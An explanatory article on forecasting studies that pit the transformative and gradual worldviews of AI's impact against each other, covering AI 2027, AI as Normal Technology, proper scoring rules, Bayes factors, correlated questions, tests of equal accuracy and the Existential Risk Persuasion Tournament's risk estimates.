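# Forecasting Studies That Compare Rival Worldviews on AI's Impact

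## Two views of AI's impact, and how forecasts are scored

In a forecasting study of rival worldviews, researchers ask people with opposing expectations about artificial intelligence (AI) to assign probabilities to the same future events, and later compare those probabilities with what happened. A worldview here is a connected set of beliefs about how AI will develop and affect society, which leads to many separate forecasts. Researchers borrowed the method from forecasting tournaments on geopolitics. They use it to study AI because informed people disagree widely about its future, and governments and firms have to plan before that disagreement is resolved.

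Some people expect AI to take over AI research within a few years and then change the world very quickly. Others expect AI to resemble electricity, with large effects that take decades to spread. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reduced the dispute to whether AI is normal. Well-informed people hold both views. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sympathises with the sceptics but notes that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take the faster view seriously, and he knows of no decisive argument against it.

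Frequent and mostly friendly debate between the camps has not settled the matter. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) complained that the other side had mostly talked past them in a long written reply. They did not recognise the cruxes it named (questions whose answers would change someone's belief about a larger question). Even on how fast people are adopting AI today, where data exist, they saw each side grow more certain of its own reading as evidence came in. Scored forecasts are one way to test such views. Each side commits to its answers before the event, and the answers are then scored by a rule both sides accepted in advance.

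### The transformative view

People who hold the transformative view expect AI to soon automate AI research and then change the world within years. The best-known statement of this view is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It tells the month-by-month story of a fictional company, OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues predict that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.

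The mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better ones. OpenBrain trains its systems above all to help with AI research. By early 2026 they speed up the company's algorithmic progress (finding better training methods, as opposed to buying more computing power) by 50%, so one week of research with AI yields what 1.5 weeks would yield without it. Later systems raise the pace to double and then triple the human rate. In March 2027 the company has a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. It runs 200,000 copies. Algorithmic progress rises to only four times the human rate, because coding labour runs into bottlenecks and diminishing returns, but the company can now build training exercises for skills its systems still lack, such as judging which experiments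 to run. During 2027 the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks.

*AI 2027* bases its forecast for 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends in straight lines. One of these trends came from METR, which measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 systems would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person years. *AI 2027* acknowledges that its forecast becomes much less certain after 2026, when the effects start to compound.

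Proponents of this argument don't think slow adoption in ordinary workplaces weakens it much. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the gradual view, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the speed, and that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and the military. A hospital may take years to approve a new tool, but an AI company can use its newest model for research immediately.

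The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI able to do nearly everything a person can do). Their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder, and in July 2025 the team moved its forecast back by a further year and a half. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to work with. If a story has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. A fair grader therefore needs the authors' probabilities and cannot simply count the details that came true.

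### The gradual view

On the gradual view, AI's effects will spread over decades, limited more by adoption and institutions than by capability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the standard version in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, two weeks after the scenario. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies and call both transformative, so the two camps disagree more about the speed and mechanism of AI's impact than about whether AI will matter.

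They divide the path from laboratory to society into steps, each with its own pace. Invention produces new methods and capabilities, such as large language models. Innovation turns these into products. Diffusion is the slow step, in which individuals learn to use the products and then organisations, laws and habits change around them. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* pair each step with the kinds of evidence that suit it, which is useful for writing forecasting questions.

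| Step | Example | Evidence | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding of researchers around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps its users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
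| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The steps also feed back on one another. Developers of self-driving cars collected data by driving, used it to improve their systems, and then collected better data with the improved systems. This loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much driving each round could involve, whereas a chess program can run through such a loop in hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever errors have serious consequences and simulation is poor. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in months, and that nothing prevents future systems from learning from as little data as people do, or less.

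The gradual view implies that fast progress in capability is not evidence against it. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it strange that readers adopted their view after a disappointing model release in 2025, and wrote that a breakthrough should not drive readers away either. This is consistent, but it means that much of the earliest evidence can't be used to test their view. Williams reports a METR assessment from November 2026 which found that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI itself. On the transformative view, this is the start of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. On the gradual view, the finding belongs in the top row of the table, while AI's impact lies in the bottom row.

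Another obstacle is that Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome but have not tried to put numbers on it. When the other camp asked what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much as it did in 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045, saying that writing such scenarios makes sense only within the rival worldview. The camps agree on more of the near future than their titles suggest. In a joint essay in Asterisk, both accepted that AI will be a normal technology until AGI in a strong sense arrives.

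### Speed and catastrophe

How fast AI will change the world is a separate question from how likely it is to end in catastrophe. People often conflate the two, since many who expect rapid change also fear it. But someone may expect superhuman AI by 2030 and think it will go well, or expect slow economic change and worry a good deal about engineered pandemics. *AI 2027* presents two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown", based on roughly the same premises.

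The arguments on the gradual side can also be accepted separately. The claim about slow economic effects depends on barriers to diffusion, while the claim about safety depends mainly on whether people can keep control of AI systems without first solving the problem of giving them the right goals. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 post from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of the labour market but is far more worried than they are about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they grant that his position is possible. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its workflows.

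Some studies compare camps on this second axis. They group participants by the probability they give to a disaster such as human extinction before 2100, with less attention to how fast they expect change to come. The results bear on the transformative and gradual views only to the extent that participants who expect faster change also think disaster is more likely. Forecasts of catastrophe are also harder to score than forecasts of speed. Even among worried forecasters, most expect no disaster in any given year, so a year without one does little to show whether they or the unworried are more accurate.

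### Questions, resolution and scores

A question is resolvable if a stranger could later decide the answer without knowing which side it favours. It needs a closing date, a data source and criteria, fixed in advance, that cover awkward cases. Resolution means applying those criteria to decide the answer.

"Will AI spread quickly?" is not resolvable, because the answer depends on how adoption is measured. One study found that 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor stress the hours. The AI Futures Project replies that time is a poor measure of importance, as the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Which camp turns out to be right could therefore depend on whether the question is about users or hours. Questions about AGI are even harder to resolve.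 Narayanan and Kapoor think people may not know, even afterwards, whether someone has built it, and they would rather see more effort go into measuring the present than into predictions nobody can resolve.

Given a resolved question, a scoring rule turns a probability into a grade. The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

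Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to the event, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. (Brier's original version adds up the squared distances for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure, so scores from different studies need checking before anyone compares them.)

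The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If the forecaster gave an event probability p, the score is ln p if the event occurred and ln(1 − p) if it did not. The score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. A forecaster who gave an event zero probability scores minus infinity if it happens.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p. The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. Scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome lacks this property. Someone who believes 70% would get the best expected score by reporting 100%, so a study that used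 this rule would reward exaggerated confidence.

The two rules can still disagree about who did better. In the invented example below, forecaster A is bold and forecaster B is cautious.

| Question | Outcome | A's forecast | A's Brier | A's log | B's forecast | B's Brier | B's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | −0.05 | 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 2 | No | 5% | 0.0025 | −0.05 | 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
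| 3 | Yes | 5% | 0.9025 | −3.00 | 30% | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| Average | | | 0.30 | −1.03 | | 0.33 | −0.86 |

A wins on the Brier score, thanks to two excellent forecasts. B wins on the logarithmic score because it penalises A's confident miss on the third question much more heavily. Both results are valid, so a study that picks its rule after seeing the outcomes can also pick its winner. Researchers should therefore name the rule at the start. The logarithmic score is also useful because the difference between two forecasters' totals is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the outcomes favour one set of forecasts over the other.

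Good calibration and a good score are different things. Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise at other levels. Suppose three of ten events occur. Someone who gave each event 30% is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. Someone who gave 90% to the three that happened and 10% to the rest scores 0.01 and is far more useful, though technically underconfident. Checking calibration also takes more questions than most studies of AI can resolve within a year or two.

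A superforecaster is a generalist who ranked among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues first used the term for the best 2% of their forecasters in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Most questions in that tournament concerned world affairs and closed within about a year. Whether the skill carries over to AI and to longer periods is an empirical question.

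### What a study is for

Researchers who want to find out which camp is more accurate need a proper scoring rule and many questions that resolve soon and on which the camps give different probabilities. The forecasters' reasons are helpful but don't affect the score.

Scores help less with finding out why people disagree. For that, participants have to break their beliefs into parts and show which part their conclusion depends on most. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, treats recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI builds better AI, as a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in their essay, because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the technology and would remain however much its design improved. The two sides could give the same probability to automated AI research by 2028, earn the same score, and still disagree entirely about what would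 follow.

Researchers can also ask participants what would change their minds, without waiting for any forecast to resolve. They ask for a person's current belief about a large question, and what that belief would be under each answer to a smaller question. Someone might put 12% on a transformed world by 2040, and say that this would rise to 40% if AI systems were running most AI research by 2028 and fall to 5% if they were not. (To be consistent, that person must give the smaller event a 20% chance.) Questions that are good for scoring forecasts can be useless for this purpose. The two camps may make clearly different forecasts about a hard benchmark, yet the result may not change the gradual side's view of society, for the reason its proponents have given. Automated research is a more promising subject, even with people who deny that it is a crux, since Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a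 footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

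## How much a set of forecasts can tell two worldviews apart

When two camps answer the same questions, one nearly always scores better. How much that should sway a neutral reader depends on how different the forecasts were and how independent the questions were, since forty related questions about AI can provide less evidence than eight unrelated ones.

### From scores to a Bayes factor

A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the observed outcomes are under one side's forecasts than under the other's. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the transformative side gave to what actually happened on each question, and q₁, q₂ and so on the gradual side's. If the n questions are independent, the probability a side gave to the whole set of outcomes is the product of its separate probabilities, so

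Bayes factor = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Logarithms turn the products into sums:

ln(Bayes factor) = (ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) − (ln q₁ + … + ln qₙ)

Each bracket is one side's total logarithmic score, so the difference between the totals is the log of the Bayes factor. In the earlier example, forecaster A gave the three outcomes a joint probability of 0.045 and forecaster B gave them 0.075, so the Bayes factor is about 1.7 in B's favor.

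If the questions are not independent, the formula still holds as long as each probability is the one the side gave after learning the earlier outcomes, because the chance of two events together is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Suppose two questions must have the same answer, and the sides give 60% and 20% to a yes on each. If both answers are yes, the correct factor is 3, because the second yes was certain once the first was known. Multiplying the original probabilities as if the questions were independent would give 3 × 3 = 9.

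Readers can use the Bayes factor to revise their own beliefs. Kass and Raftery (1995) explain in *Bayes Factors* that the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the Bayes factor. A reader who thought the gradual side four times as likely to have the better forecasts, and then saw a Bayes factor of 20 for the transformative side, should favour the transformative side by 5 to 1. A reader who started at 99 to 1 for the gradual side would give the transformative side about a 17% chance after seeing the same Bayes factor.

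On Kass and Raftery's scale, a factor below 3 is hardly worth mentioning, 3 to 20 is positive evidence, 20 to 150 is strong, and above 150 is very strong. These cut-offs are conventions, and the statistician Harold Jeffreys had called evidence strong at a factor of only 10. A forensic scientist whom Kass and Raftery cite wanted odds of 1,000 to 1 before forensic evidence alone could settle a criminal trial.

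The calculation makes sense even if neither side is right. Kass and Raftery point out that the Bayes factor can be read as the relative success of two forecasters at predicting the data. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives the same reading and develops alternatives to the Bayes factor from other proper scores. These alternatives are useful, but readers can't multiply their prior odds by a difference in Brier scores, as they can by a Bayes factor.

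The five questions below are invented, and all close at the end of 2027.

| Question | Transformative | Gradual | Outcome | Bayes factor | Difference in log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a hard research benchmark | 80% | 50% | Yes | 1.60 | +0.47 |
| AI leads most research at a top AI company | 60% | 20% | Yes | 3.00 | +1.10 |
| AI use passes 10% of US working hours | 60% | 20% | No | 0.50 | −0.69 |
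| US productivity grows by over 3% in a year | 40% | 5% | No | 0.63 | −0.46 |
| Unemployment doubles among young programmers | 20% | 10% | No | 0.89 | −0.12 |
| All five, if independent | | | | 1.35 | +0.30 |

Taken together, the five questions favour the transformative side, but by so little that a neutral reader should barely change their view. The two capability questions favour the transformative side by a factor of 4.8, while the other three favour the gradual side by a factor of 3.6.

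### How many questions it takes

Researchers can estimate before a study begins how much evidence it is likely to produce. Take a question to which the transformative side gives 60% and the gradual side 20%. A yes multiplies the odds in favour of the transformative side by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a no multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the event really has a 60% chance, the expected change in the log odds is

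0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.38

The change is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. If the gradual side's 20% is right, the expected change is about 0.33 nats in its favour, a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A Bayes factor of 20 corresponds to ln 20, or about 3 nats, so to reach it the study needs roughly 8 independent questions if the transformative side is right and 9 if the gradual side is.

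The number needed rises steeply as the forecasts come closer together.

| Forecasts | Expected nats per question, if the first is right | If the second is right | Independent questions for a Bayes factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 1.76 | 1.76 | 2 |
| 60% and 20% | 0.38 | 0.33 | 8 to 9 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 37 |
| 16% and 8% | 0.034 | 0.028 | 87 to 106 |
| 35% and 25% | 0.025 | 0.023 | 121 to 129 |

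When the gap between the two worldviews' probabilities is small, the evidence from a question grows with the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. Such a study therefore needs questions on which the two worldviews imply clearly different probabilities. One question with probabilities of 60% and 20% provides about as much evidence as fifteen questions with probabilities of 35% and 25%.

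A public bet shows how little a single question can settle. In 2022 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how abruptly AI will advance, gave 8% and at least 16% to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. At 8% and 16%, a yes would double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's, which is one bit of evidence. A no would raise Christiano's relative credibility by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the post that announced the bet, got nearly the same answer by imagining that both men started with 1,000 units of play money. Christiano would have to stake 333 units against Yudkowsky's 37 for a yes to leave Yudkowsky with twice as much as Christiano.

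These figures are averages, and luck matters a great deal in a small study. With 8 questions that the transformative side puts at 60% and the gradual side at 20%, it takes at least five yeses to reach a Bayes factor of 20 for the transformative side. Even if 60% is the correct probability for every question, the chance of getting that many is only 59%. There is also a 17% chance of three yeses or fewer, which would wrongly favour the gradual side, only slightly with three but by about 7 to 1 with two. A study needs a little over 20 such questions, all independent, to have about a 90% chance of reaching a Bayes factor of 20.

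The calculation also assumes that one side has the right probabilities. Suppose 8 of 20 such events (40%) happen. The Bayes factor is then 1.6 in favor of the transformative side, which is nearly a tie, even though both sides' probabilities were off by 20 percentage points. A forecaster who gave every event a 40% chance would have a Bayes factor of 5 over the transformative side and 8 over the gradual side.

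*Scoring Alternative Forecast Distributions* (2018) shows how to detect this by comparing each forecaster's score with the score that forecaster expected. In this example, the transformative side expected a total of −13.5 and got −15.1, while the gradual side expected −10.0 and got −15.6. Both did worse than their own forecasts implied, which the Bayes factor alone would not show.

A single careless forecast can also decide the result. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that the logarithmic score depends on the ratio between forecasts, so forecasts of 0.1% and 1% can receive very different scores. If one side gives an event 30%, the other gives it 1%, and it happens, that question alone produces a Bayes factor of 30. This is real evidence if the 1% was a considered judgement, but most of it comes from carelessness if the forecaster typed 1% to mean "unlikely".

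### Questions that share a cause

All the numbers so far assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI rarely are. Faster progress in AI capabilities makes a benchmark record, a rise in AI companies' revenue and a larger share of AI-written code all more likely. If the pace of progress surprises everyone, many answers will move in the same direction.

Treating such questions as independent can produce absurd results. Suppose the answers to 40 questions depend on whether progress is fast or slow, and the two are equally likely. Each event has an 80% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. An honest forecaster who doesn't know which it will be says 50% on every question, while a gambler bets on fast progress and says 80% on every question. Progress turns out to be fast, and 32 of the 40 events happen. If the questions are treated as independent,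 the Bayes factor favoring the gambler over the forecaster is about 2,200, even though the gambler didn't know how fast progress would be either.

The correct figure is 2, because the honest forecaster gave fast progress half the probability that the gambler did, and both expected the same outcomes if progress was fast. The honest forecaster's mistake was to treat the questions as independent. A forecaster who could revise after each outcome would have moved towards 80% after the first few questions resolved yes, and would have finished only a factor of 2 behind the gambler.

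*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cites work by Sempere and Lawsen showing that human forecasters, too, can raise their chance of doing well in a contest by betting confidently on a key hidden variable. The paper warns that a forecaster's record may rest on a few correct guesses because events in one period are connected. Writing more questions about the same period has limited benefit, because an event like the COVID-19 pandemic affects nearly all of them. The paper recommends evaluating forecasters over several separate periods.

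A rough formula shows how quickly the evidence shrinks. If every pair of questions has the same correlation ρ, then n questions are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. With n independent results, each with variance σ², the average has variance σ²/n. A common correlation multiplies that by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which has the same effect as dividing the number of questions by that amount.

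| Questions asked | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 9.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.3, 40 questions carry about as much information as 3 independent ones, and adding more questions can never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 3.3. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found the same effect for estimates whose errors follow a joint normal distribution: a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and its precision has an upper bound.

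The formula is only a guide because it assumes that all pairs of questions are equally correlated and that each question's result varies by the same amount. Real questions form clusters, so twenty about benchmarks and twenty about employment law would provide more information than forty about benchmarks. The formula also describes the precision of an average, whereas calculating an exact Bayes factor requires each side's joint probability for the whole set of outcomes.

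The right value of ρ is also hard to find. It should reflect how far the differences between the two sides' scores move together for reasons neither side foresaw. A study that covers a single period provides only one observation of the pace of AI progress, which isn't enough to estimate how much that pace drives everything else. Researchers have to choose a value by judgement and show how the result changes under other values.

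### Tests of equal accuracy

Economists usually compare forecasters with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It asks whether the difference in average score is larger than chance would explain, and doesn't require either side to have the right probabilities. For each question, researchers subtract one side's score from the other's. They then average the differences and divide by an estimate of the standard error:

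DM = √T × (average difference) / (estimated long-run standard deviation)

T is the number of forecasts. The test rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level if the statistic is above 1.96 or below -1.96. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the statistic as essentially a robust version of the ordinary t-statistic. It works with many kinds of score, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) gives the formula for proper scores of probability forecasts.

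This test needs more questions than the Bayes factor does because it assumes less. Suppose again that the two sides forecast 60% and 20% on each of a set of independent questions. If 60% is right, their Brier scores differ by 0.16 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.39 per question. The test statistic then reaches 1.96 on average after about 23 questions, and a study needs about 47 for an 80% chance of a significant result. If 20% is right, those numbers fall to about 15 and 31 questions.

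Small samples also make it harder to tell two worldviews apart. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a comparison of inflation forecasts, called its 204 to 208 observations modest for this test and applied a standard small-sample correction. Few AI studies will have even a quarter as many resolved questions.

The weak point is the estimated standard deviation, which has to allow for overlap between successive forecasts. If someone forecasts 18 months ahead every quarter, one surprise will spoil several forecasts in a row. The usual method adds up the correlations between nearby forecasts, but in a short series this can produce a negative variance estimate. A variance can't be negative, so the test statistic can't be computed. In simulations by Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), reported in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, this happened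 with forecasts six periods ahead about 20% of the time when there were 16 forecasts, over 40% when there were 8, and rarely when there were 64.

Other estimators avoid negative values, and Harvey and colleagues found one that performed well. But the analyst still has to choose a method and its settings. *ForeComp* (2026), which describes software for these tests, notes that in short samples a reasonable change to one setting can reverse the test's conclusion.

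Better estimators don't solve the problem of a shared cause. The test assumes that the differences are "weakly dependent", which, as *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) explains, roughly means that the connection between two forecasts fades as they get further apart in time. Forty AI questions that all resolve in the same December have no useful order in time, and the pace of capability progress connects them just as strongly however far apart they are on the list.

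Rare events can also make a test overstate the evidence. Suppose the transformative side gives 5% to each of 30 unlikely events, the gradual side gives 1%, and none happens. The gradual side scores better on every question by exactly the same amount, so the estimated variation in the score differences is zero and the test statistic is infinite. Yet the Bayes factor in favor of the gradual side is only about 3.4, even if the events are independent. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for forecasts of extreme values. When informative events are scarce, no valid test has much power, and the extra rejections that the Diebold–Mariano test produces are errors. Questions about catastrophe and most questions about sudden, explosive economic growth have this structure.

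The sides may also be good at different things. If the transformative side forecasts capability better and the gradual side forecasts adoption better, as in the table of five questions, the average difference between them can be near zero. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) notes that the test may have no power when the advantage shifts from one side to the other. An alternative, the fluctuation test of Giacomini and Rossi, looks for an advantage within part of the sample, but it becomes unreliable when that part is very small, and a tenth of 40 questions is only four. It is better to decide beforehand to report capability and adoption separately.

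Studies of AI forecasts also tend to publish results as they come in, which can raise the rate of false alarms if analysts stop once the evidence looks strong enough. Henzi and Ziegel (2021) simulated this in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* and found that tests meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one up to 15% of the time. They propose e-values instead, which let analysts stop whenever they like. An e-value works like a bet against the claim that one forecaster is at least as good as the other, and a value of 20 corresponds to significance at the 5% level.

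This test has less statistical power. Suppose analysts test the claim that the gradual side's 20% is at least as good as the transformative side's 60% under the Brier score. If they tune the bet to a true chance of 60%, Henzi and Ziegel's formula multiplies the evidence by 1.5 for a yes and by about 0.67 for a no, instead of 3 and 0.5. The evidence then takes about 37 questions to reach 20, instead of 8. In this simple form of the test, each question must also resolve before the sides forecast the next one.

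The method tests whether one side was better every time. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) provides similar tools for testing whether one side is better on average. They give a range for the score difference that stays valid however often people check it. These tools suit a rivalry in which each side is likely to score better on some forecasts.

### Whether the loser still adds something

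Even a clear winner may have something to learn from the loser. The forecast encompassing test looks for this by mixing the two forecasts:

combined forecast = (1 − δ) × winner's forecast + δ × loser's forecast

If the most accurate mixture gives the loser's forecast no weight (δ = 0), the winner's forecast encompasses the loser's, meaning the loser's forecast adds nothing to the mixture's accuracy. If δ is above zero, the most accurate mixture uses both forecasts.

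Suppose the transformative side says 60% on every question, the gradual side says 20%, and half the events happen. The transformative side has the better average Brier score, 0.26 against 0.34. But the best mixture gives the gradual side a weight of 0.25, which brings the forecast to 50% and the score to 0.25. A policymaker would therefore get slightly more accurate forecasts from the mixture than from the transformative side alone.

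To test whether the weight differs from zero, researchers multiply the winner's error on each question by the winner's error minus the loser's, and check whether the average is above zero. They use the same method as Diebold and Mariano, and Harvey and colleagues found that negative variance estimates were about as common in this test as in Diebold and Mariano's. In this example, the test would need nearly 70 independent questions for the expected result to pass the usual one-sided threshold. A study with a few dozen related questions may find no contribution from the loser because it is too small to detect one.

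### Between a worldview and its numbers

Every forecast depends on assumptions beyond the forecaster's worldview. To get from "diffusion takes decades" to "a 20% chance that AI use passes 10% of US working hours by the end of 2027", a forecaster has to make assumptions about how the survey will count hours, what the tools will cost and whether there will be a recession. If the forecast fails, the forecaster can blame one of these assumptions and keep the worldview.

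Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. An experiment tests a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or an assumption is wrong, but not which. If their forecasts failed, both AI camps could plausibly blame a background assumption. The transformative side could cite a chip shortage or a government that slowed development, and the gradual side could cite a survey that counted trivial use as adoption.

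Such excuses can be partly right, and we can use probability theory to calculate how much. Suppose a forecaster on the transformative side thinks there is a 10% chance that the survey will miss much of the AI use that occurs. She puts the chance of a yes at 65% if the survey works and 15% if it doesn't, so her overall forecast is 60%. If the answer is no, her belief that the survey was faulty should rise from 10% to about 21%, and it would be unreasonable to insist that she ignore that possibility.

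But she had already allowed for a faulty survey when she said 60% instead of 65%, so excusing the miss afterwards would count the same risk twice. If the gradual side said 20%, the "no" outcome still doubles the odds in its favour. The main reply to the Duhem–Quine problem in forecasting is that when both sides fix their probabilities in advance, they have to include the background risks in their numbers, and the score stands regardless of what they say later. If a side blames a different accident every year, its total score will still get worse each year.

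The reply works better for comparing forecasts than for comparing worldviews. Holders of a worldview can still say that the forecasters who represented it translated it poorly into numbers. This objection is hard to dismiss when the best-known proponents, like Narayanan and Kapoor, have not quantified their own expectations and other people have to do it for them.

People who share a worldview also disagree about forecasts. One person with the gradual view might give an event a 5% chance and another 40%, and both may be reasoning sensibly from the same beliefs. If someone with the transformative view gives it 60% and the event happens, the result favors that forecast over the first by a factor of 12, but over the second by a factor of only 1.5.

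## Tournaments between experts and generalist forecasters

When a study has only one spokesperson for each worldview, its results may reflect those people's judgement more than the worldviews, so it helps to recruit many forecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, recruited 169 forecasters. About half were experts in fields such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and the rest were superforecasters. The organisers did not set out to compare the transformative and gradual views, but the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. Of the tournament's questions, 38 now have answers.

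### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute, run by the economist Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, organised the XPT. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that he and Tetlock had found no systematic survey of long-run dangers to humanity. Many people cited the personal estimates of one philosopher, Toby Ord. An ordinary tournament would not fill the gap, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field and good short-run proxies are hard to find (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*).

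Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute count 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Another of the institute's posts mistakenly swaps these figures. The experts were 32 AI specialists, 15 people who study long-run risks in general, 12 specialists in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, and 9 in climate.

Participants began by making forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their forecasts after discussion. The organisers then merged expert teams with superforecaster teams and asked everyone to debate and update again. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their probabilities throughout, and each team compiled a wiki with the best arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones. According to Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence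 of Technological Risk* (2023), people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

Clancy counts 59 questions, while the institute counted 172 in its later grading, presumably because it treated each closing date as a separate question. All participants had to estimate the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also each received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on subjects such as AI benchmarks and spending on the largest AI training run, and could answer more.

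Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, the organisers rewarded other things. *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander's review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists rewards for accurate forecasts of intermediate events, for arguments that persuaded other participants, and for predicting what others would forecast (a method called reciprocal scoring). The organisers wanted persuasion to improve accuracy, and in their recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), they asked for explanations that would move people in the right direction.

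### The gap in long-run estimates

The table combines the overall medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) with figures Karger gave in the interview. A catastrophe means that at least 10% of the world's population dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. For each specific danger, "experts" are the specialists in that field.

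| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about the same |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in a year | 25% | 2–3% |

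The groups agreed about asteroids, where past impacts provide a base rate. Karger took this as a sign that experts do not give higher estimates for every danger. But people who gave high estimates for AI tended to do the same for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is.

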